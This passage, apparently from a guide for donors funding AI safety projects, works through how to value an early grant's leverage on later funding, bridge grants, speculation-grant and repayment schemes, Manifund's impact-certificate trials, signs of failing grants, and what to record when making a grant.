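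A first grant of $100,000 might, for example, lead to $5 million in later funding. If the $5 million would do 80% as much good elsewhere, bringing it to the project gains the equivalent of $1 million, so the first grant must raise the chance of that funding by 10 percentage points to break even. If the $5 million would do only half as much good elsewhere, a rise of 4 points is enough. The table gives the break-even rise for a $100,000 grant in other cases.

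| Later funding | 80% as good elsewhere | 50% as good elsewhere | 20% as good elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50 points | 20 points | 12.5 points |
| $5 million | 10 points | 4 points | 2.5 points |
| $20 million | 2.5 points | 1 point | 0.6 points |

An increase of ten percentage points is a lot to expect from an early grant. The American energy grants raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital by about nine points. Among scientists close to the cutoff at six research funders, those who won an early grant were only two points more likely to win another.

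Leverage rarely has to justify the whole grant. If the donor thinks the $100,000 will buy $70,000 worth of work, the grant's effect on later funding has to add only $30,000 in value. If the later funding is $5 million that would do 80% as much good elsewhere, the grant has to raise the project's chance of getting it by 3 percentage points. The donor should also compare the total value with that of the best other use of the $100,000.

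The rule is too easy to satisfy at the bottom of the table. Nobody can tell a rise of one point from no rise at all, so a donor who imagines a large enough later grant can justify almost any first grant. When the break-even rise is that small, it is safer to judge a project by its direct value and use leverage only to choose between projects that look about equally good.

The later funder may also have less money than expected. Austin Chen of Manifund asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, and said their own guess would be higher, if anything. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the companies' employees have much of their wealth tied to AI. A 10% risk of losing the later funding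 reduces a 10-point rise to 9 points, which hardly matters for one grant, but a crash would affect all of a seed funder's projects at once.

### Whether small funders still fill a gap

Large funders can now move as quickly as small ones. Coefficient Giving approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

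Coefficient Giving has also started looking for founders. Its *Project Tailwind* invites people to propose ambitious new AI safety organisations, and the team behind it is sending out talent scouts, paying for successful referrals and planning pitch days. New funds are entering the field too, and the outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund says he and his colleagues regularly advise them. On this reading, a good founder no longer needs a small grant first, and a donor who makes one mostly saves a larger funder money.

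The other reading starts from Coefficient Giving's admission that staff time limits its work. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 226 public grants from the foundation in 2025, worth about $400 million, or an average of nearly $1.8 million each. It lists about 70 staff who work on AI safety, so the foundation granted roughly $110,000 per staff member per week. A $25,000 grant that takes one of them a week to investigate is a poor use of that time, even if the project is excellent. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000.

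Both fast grants also went to people with outstanding records. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of a government institute. A recent graduate with an odd idea can't expect a decision in 12 days and may not get a conversation, since Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research, according to the bulletin.

Programmes that do take applications from strangers reject most of them. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blogger Scott Alexander's programme, which covers many causes, funded 42 of 654 applicants. He rejected some good ideas because he lacked the money or couldn't study them closely enough. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project was about as selective. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has helped choose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants four times, struggled to find worthy applications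 in 2021. By 2025, according to *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, many good applicants were outgrowing what the fund could give.

EA Funds argues that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of projects that need money, makes a similar case for work below the large funders' threshold. Both arguments come from organisations with an interest in showing that there is a funding gap for small projects. Low acceptance rates don't prove that the gap exists, because many of the rejected proposals may have been weak.

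The two readings apply to different kinds of applicants. A well-known researcher with a plan for 30 staff should probably go straight to Coefficient Giving, and a donor who funds them first will change little. A small grant is more likely to matter to someone the large funders don't know, to a project that needs $30,000 rather than $3 million, or to one that some funders can't support for legal or political reasons. Donors can find out which case they face by asking where else the applicant has applied and what happened.

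### Size and speed

The first grant should last until the project has a result that would interest the next funder, and preferably until that funder can pay. Under the timetable of *Lightcone Commons*, the new platform for shared grants, applicants wait three to six months for money, depending on how close to a deadline they apply. A group that spends $10,000 a month on a six-month test therefore needs $60,000 for the test, or $90,000 to $120,000 in total if it also has to cover its expenses during the wait. It can shorten the wait by applying before the test ends, but its evidence will then be weaker.

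A grant that is too small to finish the test is usually worse than one that is too large. If the group gets $40,000, it may run out of money two-thirds of the way through and have nothing to show the next funder. The drawbacks of a larger grant are that the same $120,000 could test two ideas instead of one, and that generous early funding can tempt a founder to hire before anyone knows whether the idea works.

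A fast decision lets work start sooner. EA Funds points out that applicants who can't get money in time may take a PhD place or a secure job instead. But a fast decision also leaves less time for checking, which makes a bad grant more likely and gives other funders less reason to trust a good one. Suppose a group would do $10,000 worth of work a month with a $50,000 grant. Two more weeks of checking would delay $5,000 worth of work, which is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of wasting the whole grant by at least 10 percentage points. Phoning two of the applicant's former colleagues takes an afternoon and will often achieve more than those two weeks. A quick refusal also helps applicants, because they can look elsewhere sooner.

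### Publishing, milestones and bridge money

Publishing a grant helps other funders find the project. It also helps donors who, according to the announcement of grantmaking.ai, can't tell from outside whether a group already has all the money it needs. The reasons for a grant are often more useful than the amount, because a later funder can check them. EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports on what its new fund supports and why.

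But a grantmaker who knows the applicant will read the published reasons may leave out the doubts, which are what another funder most needs. Publishing the reasons also makes it easier for later funders to copy the first one without thinking, and some work on sensitive subjects needs privacy. A reasonable compromise is to publish the grant with the main argument for it and share the doubts privately with other funders. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators restrict who reads each assessment. EA Funds will count private grants in its totals without listing them individually.

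Milestones, like the conditions on the last $52 million of Resolution's grant, limit what a donor can lose. A donor could also pay a $60,000 grant in two halves. If one project in three should stop halfway, this saves an average of $10,000 per grant, minus the cost of the review. However, milestones can hold a researcher to a plan that no longer makes sense, as they might have done with Joseph Bloom. At each milestone, the donor should therefore ask what the grantee has learned and now intends to do, not whether they have delivered what they promised. For a grant of a few thousand dollars, paying everything at once is simpler.

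Bridge money keeps a project going while a larger funder decides. Suppose a group needs $30,000 to last three months, and has a 50% chance of winning $600,000 if it is still together when the funder decides. If the team has a 40% chance of breaking up without the bridge grant, the grant raises the chance of the larger award by 20 percentage points. That adds $120,000 in expected funding, which is a leverage of 4. If the $600,000 would do 80% as much good elsewhere, the expected gain is 20% of the $120,000, or $24,000. The three months of work must then be worth at least $6,000 for the grant to break even.

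These figures apply only if the project has a pending application for later funding and a date by which it will get an answer. Otherwise, bridge money may only delay the end of a project that several funders have already reviewed and rejected. A donor should ask to see the application, and could offer a loan if the later award is nearly certain.

### Speculation grants and repayment

Early funders bear the risk of new projects, and larger funders often benefit later from what was learned through the early grants. Several schemes try to reward the early funders. The oldest in AI safety with substantial funding is the Speculation Grants programme, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund explains in detail in *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*.

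About 40 people, called speculators, share a budget of around $20 million from Tallinn. In principle, any of them can approve a grant within a week. The applicant still has to submit a full application to the next ordinary round, and the fund deducts the early grant from whatever that round recommends. If a group receives $50,000 early and the round recommends $120,000, it gets another $70,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, the group keeps the $50,000 but gets nothing more.

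The round also determines how much each speculator can give away next. In the fund's example, a speculator, Alice, has a budget of $200,000 and directs $50,000 of it to a group. The round's evaluators later value the grant at $33,000 by comparing it with the best dollar that Tallinn spent in the round. Tallinn decides the total amount for rewards. If he puts in three times the assessed value of all the early grants, Alice's budget grows by $99,000, from the remaining $150,000 to $249,000, though she never receives any of the money herself.

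The scheme rewards Alice for predicting what the evaluators will like. Her reward is the same whether the group would have closed without her or would have won the full $120,000 anyway. In the second case she has still brought the money forward by some months, but the growth of her budget doesn't measure her leverage. Tallinn evidently values the programme, since the combined budget has grown from $4 million to $20 million, but that growth doesn't show how often the early money changed what happened to a project.

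The programme also works as a filter, because applicants need a speculation grant to be sure of being considered in the main round. Even so, more than 200 applications reached the evaluators in 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the process was breaking down under the load and that money still moved slowly.

Lightcone Commons, where he is now an evaluator, uses a revised version of the same system. Its funders rank the projects they want to support, or the evaluators they trust, and split the cost of a shared choice in proportion to their budgets. If one funder with $2 million and another with $1 million both want to give a group $90,000, they pay $60,000 and $30,000. Funders therefore have much less reason to wait for someone else to pay. A funder could still hide its interest, hoping others will cover the whole grant, but Mowshowitz thinks the others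 would notice. The platform charges 3% on each grant, and the evaluators normally receive another 2%.

Funders on the platform can also give selected people, called direct grantors, a budget for immediate grants. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 allocated to that project in the next round goes back into the grantor's budget. Funders can then increase the budgets of grantors who chose well and repay part of a grant if the project narrowly missed being funded in the round. Oliver Habryka hopes the platform will eventually get some money to most successful applicants within two weeks. He expected few direct grants in the first round, so there is little evidence yet of how well this works.

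A commenter on Manifund's post about Timaeus proposed a simpler version that any two funders could use. A small funder gives $50,000, and if Coefficient Giving later gives the same group $500,000, $50,000 of that repays the small funder. Small funders currently have a reason to avoid projects that Coefficient Giving might support, and repayment would give them a reason to seek those projects out. It would also let them make more grants. If later funders repay 40% of what a fund gives, and the fund regrants that money each time, $1 million pays for about $1.67 million of grants.

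Repayment has the same weakness as speculation grants, because it depends on whether later money arrives, not on whether the early grant caused it. It therefore favours well-connected applicants, who will probably raise more money anyway, over outsiders for whom an early grant may make more difference. A later funder could correct for this by paying a premium for projects it hadn't heard of before the early grant.

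### Why Manifund cooled on impact certificates

Some projects sold shares called impact certificates through Manifund in 2023. These certificates make the reward for a successful project tradable. Buyers hope that a funder will pay more for the shares than they did once the project has succeeded. In theory, investors would then compete to find good projects early, and the final funder would pay only for results.

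Scott Alexander and the prediction market company Manifold ran the first trial in 2023, for projects related to forecasting. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Six months later five judges valued the projects, and the organisers promised to buy the shares at the median valuation. Only one project made money at those valuations, although two more did after the organisers decided to pay extra for them. *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* puts the total value of the projects at $21,125 to $31,125, less than the investors had spent, and Alexander rated the trial 4 out of 10.

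The investors' choices disappointed him most. They put about $8,000 into subsidising a prediction market, which the judges thought added little. Nobody invested in a news site built on forecasts, because its founder had set the price at $20,000. The founder built it with his own money, and the judges later valued it at $6,000. The one clear success was a university class on rationality, whose only investor turned $300 into $7,500. The teacher had sold all the shares, so he got none of the profit. One ambitious project was still unfinished, so the judges had to guess at its future, as they would have for an ordinary grant. Four of them suggested fairly small sums and the fifth suggested $50,000.

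Manifund (2024) reported on three more trials:

- In Alexander's 2024 grant round, projects that he didn't fund directly could sell certificates. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 of them, compared with $1.35 million in direct grants to 33 others. Interest was so low that Manifund gave 24 people $500 each to invest.
- A fund for Manifold's own community paid $16,000 to 12 projects. The best ones had attracted no investment at the start, so a simple prize would have worked as well.
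- An essay competition with ChinaTalk attracted no investors, and the certificates confused the people who entered.

Manifund concluded that investors were hard to attract, that the system confused people, and that it had found no case in which certificates led to better funding decisions. The trials were small, and the 2024 round offered investors only projects that had missed out on direct grants, so they don't rule certificates out. Manifund still hopes to bring them to AI safety, but the market would need a large buyer that investors trust, most obviously Coefficient Giving. That buyer would have to spend money on finished work that it could have spent on new projects, which is worthwhile only if the prospect of being paid attracts early investors who choose projects better than the buyer's own staff.

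### Signs that a grant is failing

When making the first grant, the donor should set a date by which they expect the project to have a second funder. If it has none by then, the donor should ask where the project applied and what the funders said. Several refusals for the same reason are a bad sign. But the project may also lack a second funder because it has finished its work, or because the funders could not legally support it.

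Another warning sign is work that drifts towards whatever funders currently like. A group that set out to study one problem may describe itself differently in each new proposal, or drop its hardest question because a large foundation finds it obscure. It may then raise plenty of follow-on funding without doing the work the first donor wanted. The donor can compare the latest proposal with the original and ask what prompted each change. A disappointing experiment is a good reason to change direction, and a better one than a funder's new programme.

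Some projects survive on a series of small grants without producing anything that would change a sceptic's mind. Each grant can look reasonable by itself, since another three months costs little compared with what the donors have already spent. Each extension should pass the same test as a new grant, because the money already spent is irrelevant. Donors can enforce this by asking someone who didn't approve the first grant to judge the second extension.

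### What to write down at the time

When the donor makes the grant, it takes less than an hour to write down most of the information needed to judge its leverage fairly. A year later, what followed will influence how the people involved remember the decision.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The later funder, the likely amount and the date | Shows whether the donor predicted the money or only noticed it afterwards |
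| The chance of that money with the grant and without it | Gives an estimate of leverage that hindsight can't change |
| The applicant's other applications, savings and job offers | Helps to show what would have happened after a refusal |
| The result that would count as success, and as failure | Stops almost any result from looking like progress |
| The score of every applicant, and the cutoff | Allows a comparison of narrow winners with narrow losers |
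| Whose money paid for the grant | Prevents the donor from counting the same person's later gifts as new money |

Before hearing the decision, applicants should describe what they would do without the grant, because gratitude could bias their answer afterwards. They may still exaggerate how badly they need the money, so evidence such as a job offer is more reliable than a statement.

A funder can later check part of its forecast. If it estimated that each of 40 grants had a 30% chance of attracting more money, about 12 should have attracted it. If 20 did, the funder was too pessimistic about its grantees, but its grants may not have helped them any more than it thought. To learn how much the grants helped, it has to find out what happened to the applicants it turned down. A funder that can't choose between two applicants could draw lots to decide which one to fund, then follow both. One pair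 proves very little, but several funders who did this for years could pool their results.

When a larger funder later supports the project, the donor should ask that funder, while memories are fresh, whether the first grant affected the size or timing of its own.
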